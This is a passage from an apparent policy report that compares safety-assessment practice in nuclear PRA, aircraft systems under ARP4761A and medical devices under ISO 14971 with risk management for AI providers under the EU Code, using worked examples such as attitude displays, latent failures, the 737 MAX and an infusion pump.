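The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safety Guide SSG-3 (Rev. 1), which calls the method probabilistic safety assessment, describes much the same steps for modelling accidents up to core damage and recommends independent review. But the IAEA does not license reactors, and the guide makes recommendations to countries with very different regulators. It has no capability categories or procedure for closing findings, so each national regulator has to decide when a model is good enough. The revised guide does include accidents that affect several reactors on one site, which a single earthquake or flood can cause. In the United States, ASME and ANS were still developing a standard for modelling these accidents, according to the NRC page, last updated in March 2025.

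The NRC has been slow to endorse new editions of the ASME/ANS standard. In November 2020, Gilbertson and colleagues expected Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.200 to endorse the next edition. ASME and ANS published that edition in May 2022, with a section on newly developed methods. In March 2025 the NRC was still planning to endorse it in a revision of the guide, so the main endorsed standard was 16 years old. The NRC had used Revision 3 to fill the most serious gap. Still, an approach that counts only what the regulator has endorsed is clear but slow, and AI methods change far faster than reactor methods do.

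The NRC has been more tentative about reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant. It issued *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022) as a trial guide, to gather experience before the staff settled their position. The trial period ended in May 2024. In August 2026 the NRC (2026) reissued the guide with minimal changes, again for trial use, because the staff thought testing it on actual applications was the best way to resolve the remaining technical issues. The trial guide also has a wider scope, covering every source of radioactive material at the plant and accidents through to their consequences for people.

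In October 2024 the NRC proposed 10 CFR Part 53, a licensing framework for reactors of any design. Under the proposal, PRA would help select the accidents that a design must withstand, so it would shape the safety case from the start. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole and issue final rules by late November 2026. In June 2026 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which accepts an industry method for using risk information to evaluate changes to a plant (NRC, 2026).

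One approach in these newer documents does not depend on accident frequencies. A 2026 letter in the NRC's records sorts power reactors into two tiers by the radiation dose an accident could cause at the site boundary if no safeguard reduced it. The dividing line is 25 rem. The capability tiers in the EU Code follow a similar logic.

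## Assessing the safety of aircraft systems under ARP4761A

The NRC's newest documents sort reactors by how much harm an accident could cause, and aviation regulators similarly sort aircraft failures by how severe their effects would be. The more severe the effects, the rarer the manufacturer must show the failure to be, and the more thorough the analysis must be. ARP4761A is the aerospace industry's guide to that analysis.

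### The rule, the guidance and the industry practice

In the United States, the rule is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers the systems on large aircraft. A revision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, took effect on 26 September 2024. The text in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) covers failure conditions, which are aircraft states caused by one or more failures or errors. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", a hazardous one "extremely remote" and a major one "remote". The rule defines these terms in words. A remote condition may occur several times across a number of aircraft of one type, while an extremely improbable one is not expected to occur in the whole life of the fleet.

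The numbers come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular better known as AC 25.1309-1B. The circular describes an acceptable way to comply with the rule, but it is not law, and a manufacturer may propose another way.

The circular refers to industry documents for the detailed method. The engineering standards body SAE International published the 692-page *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), or ARP4761A, and states that "other processes may be equally effective". The European counterpart is *ED-135*, which the standards body EUROCAE wrote jointly with an SAE committee. So the law sets the required result, the regulator adds numbers and principles, and the industry provides a voluntary method.

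The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching rule, CS 25.1309, with its own guidance, AMC 25.1309. Under EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023), an amendment applies to applications submitted after it enters into force. As with the NRC's four-year rule, applicants can look up which version applies to their application.

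It is less obvious which edition of the industry guide each regulator recognises. The FAA's August 2024 circular cites ARP4761 under its older title and without a revision letter, but tells readers to use the latest version, which by then was revision A. EASA introduced its current limits on hidden failures in January 2020, almost four years before revision A came out, so that amendment cannot have referred to it. A manufacturer that wants to use revision A in Europe would be wise to agree this with EASA at the start.

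An advisory group recommended common criteria for all aircraft systems in 2010, but EASA did not adopt them until 2020 and the FAA until 2024. In the meantime, a manufacturer that wanted approval from both regulators had to satisfy both sets of rules or negotiate exceptions.

Neither the circular nor ARP4761A covers deliberate attacks. The FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage, and SAE excludes security threats from ARP4761A. The NRC's guide does not cover deliberate attacks either.

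### Following one function through the procedure

The procedure starts with a functional hazard assessment. Analysts list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. They don't yet need to know which equipment will perform each function.

One example is the function of showing pilots the aircraft's attitude, meaning whether its nose is up or down and whether its wings are level. In cloud, pilots can't judge this by looking out of the window. The table gives plausible classes for four failure conditions in an aircraft where each pilot has a main screen and both share a small standby instrument. The classes in a real assessment would depend on the aircraft.

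| Failure condition | Class | What the class means | Limit per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One main screen goes blank | Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³, with no calculation required |
| Both main screens go blank, standby works | Major | Significantly more work, or distress and possibly injuries in the cabin | About 10⁻⁵ |
| One main screen shows the wrong attitude with no warning | Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
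| Every display shows the wrong attitude | Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

Wrong information is often worse than none, because pilots notice a blank screen and switch to another instrument. An analyst who considered only the loss of the function would miss the two most severe failure conditions in the table.

The class also determines how much analysis the FAA expects. For the blank screen, engineers review the design and installation and confirm that the fault can't spread to other functions. For a major failure condition, they can often rely on the service history of similar equipment if they identify the differences and explain why the history still applies. If the system is new but not complex, a reasoned argument without numbers may be enough. A complex system with backups may need a fault tree without numbers, to check that no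 single failure disables every channel.

Hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions usually need a detailed quantitative analysis. The FAA allows exceptions for very simple, conventional installations and for complex systems that closely match an approved design in every relevant respect. In the second case, the manufacturer must be able to show that the earlier design complies, which typically means having all of its design data. New systems, which have the least failure data, therefore need the most analysis.

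Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues describe the order of the remaining steps in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*. Alongside the hazard assessment of the whole aircraft, engineers carry out a preliminary aircraft safety assessment to check whether the proposed architecture could meet the targets. They then repeat the hazard assessment for each system, along with a preliminary system safety assessment that turns the targets into requirements for the equipment.

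For the attitude displays, the engineers might draw a fault tree with two branches. If both main screens show the wrong attitude no more than once in 100,000 hours, and the standby instrument is also wrong in no more than one of 10,000 such cases, the combined rate is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

These figures are budgets, because nobody has built the equipment yet. The supplier of the standby instrument now has a figure to meet, and the aircraft's designers must keep the instrument independent of the main screens.

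Once the design is final, the system safety assessment replaces the budgets with failure rates for the chosen parts and checks the result against the targets. The aircraft safety assessment then considers all the systems together, because several minor or major failures with a common cause could add up to something much worse. Aircraft engineers use their risk models to decide what to build, whereas the owner of an existing reactor models a plant that is already built.

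Mbaye and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center point out that a poor hazard assessment leads to the wrong requirements, and that rigorous testing against those requirements won't make the aircraft safe. ARP4761A specifies what the hazard table must contain and gives examples, but they find that it offers little help with identifying the functions or handling complex interactions, and that different experts often produce different lists. They consider the method adequate for conventional aircraft but not for those that take over tasks from the pilot. A provider working out harm scenarios under the EU Code faces much the same difficulty, with less experience to draw on.

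### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic conditions dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British regulators started from the accident rate of the time, roughly one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused about 10% of these accidents. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

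That figure covered every catastrophic failure condition on the aircraft combined. Adding them all up proved onerous, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The first figure was a rough count, the second a rough estimate, and the third an assumption that made the work manageable. The resulting limit has not changed since. If a modern aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as the British regulators meant to allow.

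A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will fly 90 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, one failure condition would occur 0.09 times on average over the fleet's life, which roughly fits the FAA's description of something nobody expects to happen. But 100 such conditions would cause about nine accidents. The FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals, and that it keeps them because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. That safety record results from the whole approach, including design rules that use no numbers, so it doesn't show that 10⁻⁹ was the right figure.

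Because data on component failures are seldom precise, the FAA accepts results "on the order of" the target probability, which for hazardous and catastrophic conditions can mean up to three times the target. However, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The FAA also publishes a table of some of the inputs. An analyst may assume, without further justification, that a cargo compartment catches fire on 4 in 100 million flights and that pilots reject 1.5 in 10,000 take-offs. For some conditions the table gives an older figure beside a newer one. The older value for flights that need a stall warning, for example, is 1 in 100, while a 2017 update by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre put it at 4 in a million, 2,500 times lower. For conditions with no accepted data, such as air colder than −70 °C, the analyst must justify a figure or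 assume that the condition is present.

### No single failure, however unlikely

A catastrophic failure condition must also not result from a single failure. The designer has to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. A part that failed once in 100 billion hours would meet the numerical target, but the design would still not comply if that failure alone could bring down the aircraft. This requirement is deterministic, like the rule that a reactor must keep emergency power after any single failure.

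The exceptions are narrow. The designer does not have to assume a single failure combined with an operating or environmental condition that is extremely remote, and the regulator may accept other justified exceptions case by case. A manufacturer can also argue that a failure mode is not foreseeable. The FAA accepts this argument if any knowledgeable, experienced person would "unequivocally conclude" that the failure would not occur, and it does not allow the argument to use probabilities.

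The rule is stricter than it sounds because the FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent. In the reactor example, a shared cause disabled both diesel generators with a probability of 0.001, and the analyst included that probability in the model. If one cause could disable two channels on an aircraft, and losing both would be catastrophic, the design would be unacceptable however low the probability. The manufacturer would have to remove the shared cause or contain its effects.

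Three analyses look for shared causes:

- **Zonal safety analysis** examines each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. The cables of both main attitude displays might run beside the same hot-air duct, for example.
- **Particular risks analysis** takes events from outside the systems, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike, lightning or leaking fluid, and follows each one to everything it could hit.
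- **Common mode analysis** goes back to the fault tree and tests each claim that two failures are independent. The same mechanic may have installed both displays wrongly, or both may contain the same design error.

An AI provider that claims a misuser must get past two safeguards would need something like the common mode analysis to check whether the same trick defeats both.

Design errors need separate treatment because they do not occur at random. Engineers cannot test every state of a complex system, so the FAA accepts planned checks during development instead. These checks are more rigorous where an error could have more severe effects.

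### The failure that nobody notices

If a backup fails without anyone noticing, the aircraft keeps flying normally, but one more failure could be fatal. The FAA calls these unnoticed failures latent.

Suppose that a control channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that its backup fails unnoticed at 10⁻⁶ per hour. Losing both would be catastrophic. Mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours. Just after a check, the chance that the backup has failed is close to zero, and just before the next one it has risen to about one in 1,000. On average it is one in 2,000, so the combined rate is

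10⁻⁵ × 0.0005 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

That rate is five times the target, and too high even with the FAA's tolerance. If mechanics check the backup every 100 hours, the average chance falls to one in 20,000 and the combined rate to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target.

The FAA's circular contains two ways of calculating this probability. One appendix averages over all the flights between checks, as above. The worked example in another appendix uses the probability at the end of the interval, which doubles both answers, to 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹. The choice of method doesn't change whether the design passes with checks every 1,000 hours or every 100 hours. But for intervals between 300 and 600 hours, once the analyst applies the tolerance of three, the design passes under the first method and fails under the second. A reviewer therefore needs to know which method an analysis used.

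Averages also conceal something. In a fleet of 2,000 of these aircraft, one on average is flying with a dead backup. The people on board face a risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 10,000 times the target, and nobody knows. The 2024 rule therefore sets specific limits for catastrophic conditions that need only two failures, if either could stay hidden for more than one flight:

- once the hidden failure is present, the average probability that further failures complete the catastrophe must be "remote", or about 10⁻⁵ per hour;
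- the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure must not add up to more than 1/1000.

These limits apply in addition to the overall target. The table compares the two versions of the example with two combinations of failures from the FAA's worked case, using the end-of-interval convention throughout.

| Combination | Combined rate (limit 10⁻⁹) | Chance of the hidden failure (limit 1/1000) | Rate of the remaining failure (limit 10⁻⁵) | Result |
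| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example, checked every 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 1/1000 | 10⁻⁵ | Fails on the combined rate |
| Example, checked every 100 hours | 10⁻⁹ | 1/10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | Passes |
| FAA case, checked every 1,000 hours | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4/1000 | 10⁻⁷ | Fails on the hidden failure |
| FAA case, checked every 10 hours | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Fails on the remaining failure |

The first design barely meets both specific limits but misses the overall target. In the FAA's worked case, by contrast, the seven combinations add up to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which meets the overall target, but the system doesn't comply because individual combinations break the specific limits.

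Before relying on more frequent checks, the manufacturer must eliminate hidden failures as far as practical, for instance with a monitor that warns the crew. For these two-failure conditions, it must also show that adding more protection is impractical. If the backup could test itself before every flight, the combined rate for a flight of two and a half hours would fall to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. The specific limits would also no longer apply, because the failure could not stay hidden for more than one flight.

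Where the analysis does depend on a check by mechanics, the FAA now requires the manufacturer to list that check among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations, which oblige whoever flies the aircraft to keep to the 100-hour interval. By contrast, the EU Code asks an AI provider to report its assumptions about how people will use a model, but it does not oblige users to behave that way.

### What revision A added

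The 1996 edition of ARP4761 concentrated on individual systems. Revision A makes the preliminary and final assessments of the whole aircraft separate steps in the procedure. It also adds cascading effects analysis, which traces how a failure in one system affects others that depend on it. Engineers could often manage these links informally on older aircraft with fairly separate systems, but today many functions may share one computer or sensor.

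Revision A also covers model-based safety analysis. Traditionally, an analyst builds the fault tree by hand from the drawings and has to revise it whenever the design changes. In a model-based analysis, engineers describe in a formal language how each component behaves when it works and when it fails. Software then finds which combinations of failures lead to the failure condition.

*Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020) describes a project for the FAA that tried such methods before the revision came out. Software deduced fault trees for a small lamp circuit and then for a wheel brake system. This makes it easier to keep the safety analysis consistent with a changing design and avoids the risk that a tired analyst will overlook a combination of failures, but the software can only combine failures that someone put into the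 model.

The same study surveyed accidents in which faults spread between connected systems. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, sent false spikes in the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) to the flight controls, which abruptly pitched the nose down. Fifty-three people went to hospital, 12 of them with serious injuries. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that in such cases the components downstream of the error typically do what their designers specified. Testing each component against its specification would not find the problem, because the specification didn't cover the bad input.

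### What the procedure assumes about pilots

Many failures are survivable only if the crew reacts correctly, so the severity class often depends on what the analyst expects pilots to do. The FAA asks manufacturers to verify that warnings appear when they should, that pilots will recognise them, and that pilots can reasonably be expected to complete the required action in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists should judge this together, using simulator or flight tests for complex situations.

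The FAA does not ask for the probability of crew error, because it considers such estimates "not currently feasible". If the analyst judges that the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the calculation may assume that the crew will act correctly, even if that judgement was borderline. Reactor analysts do estimate the probability of operator error, including for operators working under stress after an earthquake. Their estimates are uncertain, but they allow the model to include operator failure.

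EASA has also found this area difficult. According to its guidance in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, showing compliance with requirements about human abilities is often "subject to a great deal of interpretation".

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. In both cases, a sensor had wrongly indicated a high angle of attack, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

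Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. The first version activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised that limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS read one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

Boeing's hazard assessment classified unintended activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. The major classification set the probability limit at 10⁻⁵ per hour, required less analysis than a more severe one, and did not trigger the ban on single failures. A hypothetical sensor that gives a falsely high reading once in a million hours would meet the limit for a major condition but exceed the limit for a hazardous one by a factor of ten. If Boeing had classified the condition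 as catastrophic, it could not have relied on a single sensor, however rarely that sensor failed.

Whether the failure was classified as major or catastrophic depended on how quickly the pilots responded. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the movement of the tail within seconds, pull back on the controls, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch off the electric motor that drives the tail. The US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic.

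Indonesia's accident investigator, the KNKT, concluded in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. MCAS could activate again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had considered repeated activations no worse than a single activation, because it expected the crew to cancel each one completely. The Lion Air captain countered the system more than 20 times before he handed over control and the aircraft dived. The KNKT also traced the false reading to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and criticised the lack of information about MCAS in the pilots' manuals and training.

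In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, focused on how Boeing had tested its assumptions. Boeing had put pilots in a simulator and moved the tail as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the sensor fault that could set MCAS off. On the accident flights, that fault also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, and it caused speed and altitude readings to disagree. The crews therefore had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms, rather than from the one clear symptom the test pilots had faced.

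A Joint Authorities Technical Review, with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as one complete function in its certification documents. Information about MCAS was scattered across the documents, and some of it did not reflect later design changes. The review also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

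Boeing followed a procedure much like the one above, but its error was in the initial classification rather than the arithmetic. It assigned the wrong class because it relied on simulator tests that left out the sensor fault and the alarms it caused. The procedure therefore required less analysis than the system needed. Boeing also failed to reconsider the class properly after the software gained more power. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it uses an early judgement of a risk's severity to decide how thoroughly to model that risk, especially if the model's capabilities grow afterwards.

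The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. Congress then passed a law instructing the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. The FAA says its 2024 circular carries out this instruction. Analysts should now consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and should not use crew action as a substitute for sound design.

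The circular also requires manufacturers to identify and justify their assumptions, data sources and methods. Where they can't validate a critical assumption, they must build in extra caution or show that the conclusion doesn't depend on it. In 2014, four years before the Lion Air crash, the NTSB recommended written guidance on this for designs with new technology.

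## Managing medical device risk under ISO 14971

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, wrote a single risk management standard for pacemakers, scalpels, hepatitis tests and diagnostic software. *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), better known as ISO 14971, requires each manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. Aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, can look up how rare a failure must be once they have classified its severity. ISO 14971 also doesn't prescribe a method of analysis, but it does fix the steps a manufacturer must take and the records it must keep.

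ISO (2019) explains in an annex that it set no levels of acceptable risk because the committee thought a universal level would be meaningless for such varied devices. The committee considered local laws, customs and values a better basis for the decision. The standard is 36 pages long, compared with 692 for ARP4761A. ISO confirmed this third edition in March 2025.

### Criteria before analysis

The manufacturer's top management first writes a policy on how to set criteria for acceptable risk. For each device, a risk management plan sets the actual criteria, assigns responsibilities, and describes how the manufacturer will check its safeguards and collect information after sale. The plan must also include methods for judging risks whose probability nobody can estimate and for judging all the remaining risks together.

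ISO (2020) warns in ISO/TR 24971, a companion guide to ISO 14971, that if a manufacturer sets its criteria for acceptable risk after the assessment, the results could influence them. A company that has just calculated five injuries per million treatments may well conclude that five is acceptable. An AI provider that writes its own risk tiers is open to the same temptation.

The manufacturer records the results in a risk management file. For each hazard, a reader must be able to trace the analysis, the decision on acceptability, the safeguards, the evidence that the manufacturer checked them, and the remaining risk. The file must also name whoever carried out the analysis. ISO's usual test of compliance is to inspect this file. An inspector can easily spot a missing step, but may not notice a poor analysis that includes every step.

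### An infusion pump, from use to injury

A pump that delivers a strong painkiller into a patient's vein can serve as an example, using invented numbers. The analysis starts with the intended use, meaning which patients will receive the drug, who will operate the pump and where. The manufacturer must then document reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is any use it did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as a nurse typing 50 instead of 5.0.

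Foreseeable misuse can also be deliberate. ISO's guide describes a single-use device with a warning against reuse. Tests showed that users would understand the warning but that some were likely to ignore it. The manufacturer therefore has to assess the risk of reuse and may need another safeguard.

The standard also covers data and systems security. Jos van Vroonhoven (2022) notes in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* that sabotage usually falls outside foreseeable misuse, but that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee attacks by hackers. In this respect, ISO 14971 is closer to the problem of AI misuse than the reactor and aircraft guides, which exclude deliberate attacks.

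Next, the manufacturer identifies the characteristics that affect safety, such as flow-rate accuracy, and then the hazards. It has to consider normal operation as well as faults, because a device such as a scalpel or defibrillator can injure someone while working as intended. For the pump, the hazard is delivery of the drug at the wrong rate. The hazardous situation is a patient receiving an overdose that nobody notices, and the harm is injury from slowed breathing.

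An annex to ISO 14971 divides the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose that an undetected overdose occurs in 1 of 10,000 treatments and injures 1 of 20 patients exposed to it. Then

P = P1 × P2 = 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per treatment,

or 10 injuries in two million treatments. In those two million treatments, 200 patients receive the overdose and 190 of them escape injury.

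The split is useful because estimating the two numbers takes different knowledge. Engineers and nurses can judge how often the pump might deliver too much, while doctors can judge what an overdose does to a patient. But a manufacturer may estimate P directly, and may use words instead of numbers if it records what the words mean.

P1 may result from a sequence of events. If nurses enter a wrong rate in 1 of 500 treatments and a colleague's check misses 1 in 20 of these errors, P1 is 1 in 10,000. ISO's guide uses this multiplication for independent events. But on an understaffed ward, nurses may make more errors just when their colleagues check less carefully. If the check missed 1 in 4 errors, there would be 50 injuries instead of 10. The standard requires manufacturers to consider combinations of events, but unlike the aviation procedure, it has no separate analysis for shared causes.

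The same overdose could make one patient drowsy and kill another. Van Vroonhoven advises treating the two harms as separate risks. He also warns against considering only the worst harm, because a milder one may be common enough to pose the greater risk.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

Some faults are random, such as a part wearing out, and engineers can often quantify their probability. Others are systematic, where a mistake in design, manufacture or instructions causes the same failure whenever certain conditions arise. ISO's guide gives the example of software whose designers forgot to specify what happens when its database is full. If the pump stored its drug settings in such a database, it might overwrite one drug's dose limit with another's.

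According to ISO, there is no consensus on how to calculate the probability of a systematic fault, and measuring its frequency would take extensive data. When a manufacturer can't estimate the probability of a harm, the standard therefore requires it to list the possible consequences and use that list to decide whether the risk is acceptable and how to control it. In such cases, the acceptability criteria can be based on severity alone.

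For the pump, the manufacturer would write down that a full database could cause a fatal overdose. If its criteria do not allow a potentially fatal fault of unknown probability, it has to act, for example by making the software refuse new entries when the database is full and adding a separate mechanical limit on the flow. ISO's guide tells manufacturers to concentrate on preventing systematic faults instead of estimating their risk. (A separate standard, IEC 62304, covers how they develop the software.)

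Under this rule, a manufacturer can't dismiss a harm for lack of data. But the rule gives no way to compare two potentially fatal faults when one is far more likely than the other. Where information is scarce, the standard allows a deliberately pessimistic estimate of probability, which gives some indication of the risk. It doesn't say how much information a manufacturer needs before it may use a numerical probability.

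### Controls in a fixed order

Suppose that the manufacturer's criteria allow a serious injury in no more than one in a million treatments. At five in a million, the pump fails. The standard then gives three kinds of control, in order of priority:

1. inherently safe design, such as a drug reservoir too small to hold a dangerous dose;
2. protective measures, such as an alarm or a limit on the rate a nurse can enter;
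3. safety information and, where appropriate, training.

ISO 14971 ranks safe design first because it is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may not follow warnings. This ranking applies to every device, even one with no record of past failures.

Suppose a smaller reservoir would need refilling too often to be practical, so the manufacturer instead adds a limit that stops nine out of ten wrong entries. It has to verify that the limit is in the final product and that it reduces the risk. It must then check whether the limit creates new hazards. For example, a patient in severe pain might urgently need a dose above the limit and suffer while a doctor overrides it.

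| Hazardous situation | P1 | P2 | Injuries in two million treatments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undetected overdose, original pump | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 10 |
| Undetected overdose, pump with limit | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 |
| Limit delays an urgent dose | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 |

The limit prevents nine injuries and causes one. Both remaining risks are 5 × 10⁻⁷ per treatment, which meets the criterion.

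If a risk still exceeds the criteria and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may try to show that the medical benefits outweigh it. It can't count its own commercial advantages as benefits. If the evidence doesn't support this, the manufacturer can change the device or narrow its intended use, for instance by excluding vulnerable patients. Van Vroonhoven writes that it otherwise has to abandon the device.

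### The overall risk, and what happens after sale

Each of a device's risks can be acceptable on its own while the device as a whole is too dangerous. If the pump had 40 separate risks of injury, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per treatment, they would add up to about 40 injuries in two million treatments. Concorde's British regulators handled a similar problem by dividing a total limit among 100 assumed failure conditions. ISO 14971 instead requires the manufacturer to evaluate the overall remaining risk against the device's benefits, using the method in its risk management plan. That method may be the judgement of a team of experts, and the standard doesn't require the manufacturer to add up the individual risks.

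Before the first sale, the manufacturer must check that it has carried out its risk management plan and has a way to collect information about the device in use. It must collect this information actively, not just wait for complaints. Sources include users, suppliers, service staff and public reports about similar products. ISO's guide suggests that novel treatments or technologies may warrant studies of patients after the device goes on sale.

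ISO justifies this requirement by arguing that no model, however detailed, can replace experience with the device in use. The pump's risk model predicts one injury in the first million treatments. If hospitals report six, the model is probably wrong, because if it were right, six or more injuries would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The manufacturer must then review the file, decide whether to reassess the risk, and consider what to do about pumps already in hospitals. Management also considers the findings when it next reviews the whole risk management process.

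### A choice of techniques

The annex on techniques covers six methods, including fault trees and event trees, according to the contents listed by DIN, the German standards body. Preliminary hazard analysis identifies hazards early, when few design details exist. In a hazard and operability study, analysts consider what would happen if, say, a flow were absent, or higher or lower than intended. Hazard analysis and critical control points is a method from food production for finding the steps at which a manufacturer can prevent contamination or a similar hazard.

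The sixth is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team asks how each part of a device or process could fail and what would follow. In many versions, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to rank the failures.

The guide requires none of these techniques and states that other approaches can satisfy ISO 14971. A method that suits a pump's electronics may be useless for a scalpel or a blood test. ISO notes that analysts often need more than one technique. FMEA starts from failures, so it can miss harm from a device that works as intended. *Managing risk for medical devices* (2025), published by ICON, a company that runs research for device manufacturers, recommends adding a method that starts from the harm or hazard, so that the analysis covers combinations of events as well as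 single faults. ICON describes ISO 14971 as a framework that the manufacturer must fill with suitable analyses.

If another standard or a regulation requires a specific method for a particular type of device, the manufacturer has to use that method too.

### State of the art as accepted good practice

ISO 14971 defines state of the art as the "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on the consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. According to a note to the definition, this means what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology and medicine", which is not necessarily the most technologically advanced solution. Under the EU Code, by contrast, generally accepted practice could fail to qualify as state of the art.

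Manufacturers mainly use the state of the art to decide how safe a device has to be. They must consider it when writing their policy on acceptable risk and monitor whether it changes. Technical standards for particular devices supply much of the detail. *Relation of BS EN ISO 14971 with other standards*, from the British standards body BSI, treats those standards as representing the generally acknowledged state of the art. If a standard for infusion pumps specified an alarm for excessive flow, the manufacturer could point to that alarm as an accepted solution.

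If a competitor developed a pump that monitors the patient's breathing and stops by itself, that one advanced product wouldn't change what the field generally accepts. But if most new pumps had this feature and a revised standard described it, the manufacturer would have to reconsider whether its older pump was still acceptable, even if the pump itself hadn't changed.

ISO 14971 also uses the term differently from Measure 3.3, because no clause in the standard requires a manufacturer's risk analysis method to be state of the art. A manufacturer could analyse a very advanced pump with a decades-old technique and still comply, provided the technique found the hazards.

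### Where the standard has legal force

ISO 14971 is voluntary unless a regulator makes it mandatory. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation adopted it word for word as the US edition, *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which leaves use of the standard to the reader's professional judgement.

In the European Union, Regulation 2017/745 sets the legal requirements for most medical devices. Under Article 8, authorities presume that a device that complies with a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the Official Journal for this purpose. ÚNMS SR's *Medical devices* (2020), the Slovak edition of ISO 14971, records that the European standards body CEN approved ISO's text without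 modification. The Official Journal now lists this European edition together with a 2021 amendment. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then show for itself that it meets the requirements.

Article 55 of the AI Act provides for the same mechanism. Providers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Complying with that standard would then give them a presumption of conformity.

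Even with the presumption, a manufacturer cannot set its criteria as it likes, because Annex I of the Regulation requires it to reduce risks as far as possible without adversely affecting the balance of benefit and risk. ISO 14971 on its own lets a manufacturer stop reducing a risk once it meets the manufacturer's own criteria. If the pump's criteria had allowed ten injuries per million treatments, the original design would have passed at five per million, and the standard would not have required the limit on dose rates. The Regulation would still have required the limit, because it prevents nine injuries for each one it causes.

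ISO 14971 and the Regulation are compatible because the standard requires the criteria for acceptable risk to follow the applicable law. A note in the standard lists three policies a manufacturer can adopt. One has almost the same wording as the Regulation, and a manufacturer selling in the EU has to adopt it. This is why van Vroonhoven finds no conflict between the two documents even though the Regulation is stricter. Earlier editions had the same difficulty. ISO's *Medical devices*, an older European edition, contrasted the standard's range of options with the stricter duty in EU law.

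The Regulation can also require more disclosure than ISO 14971, which requires manufacturers to inform users of significant remaining risks. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* cites provisions in the Regulation that require manufacturers to disclose any remaining risks.

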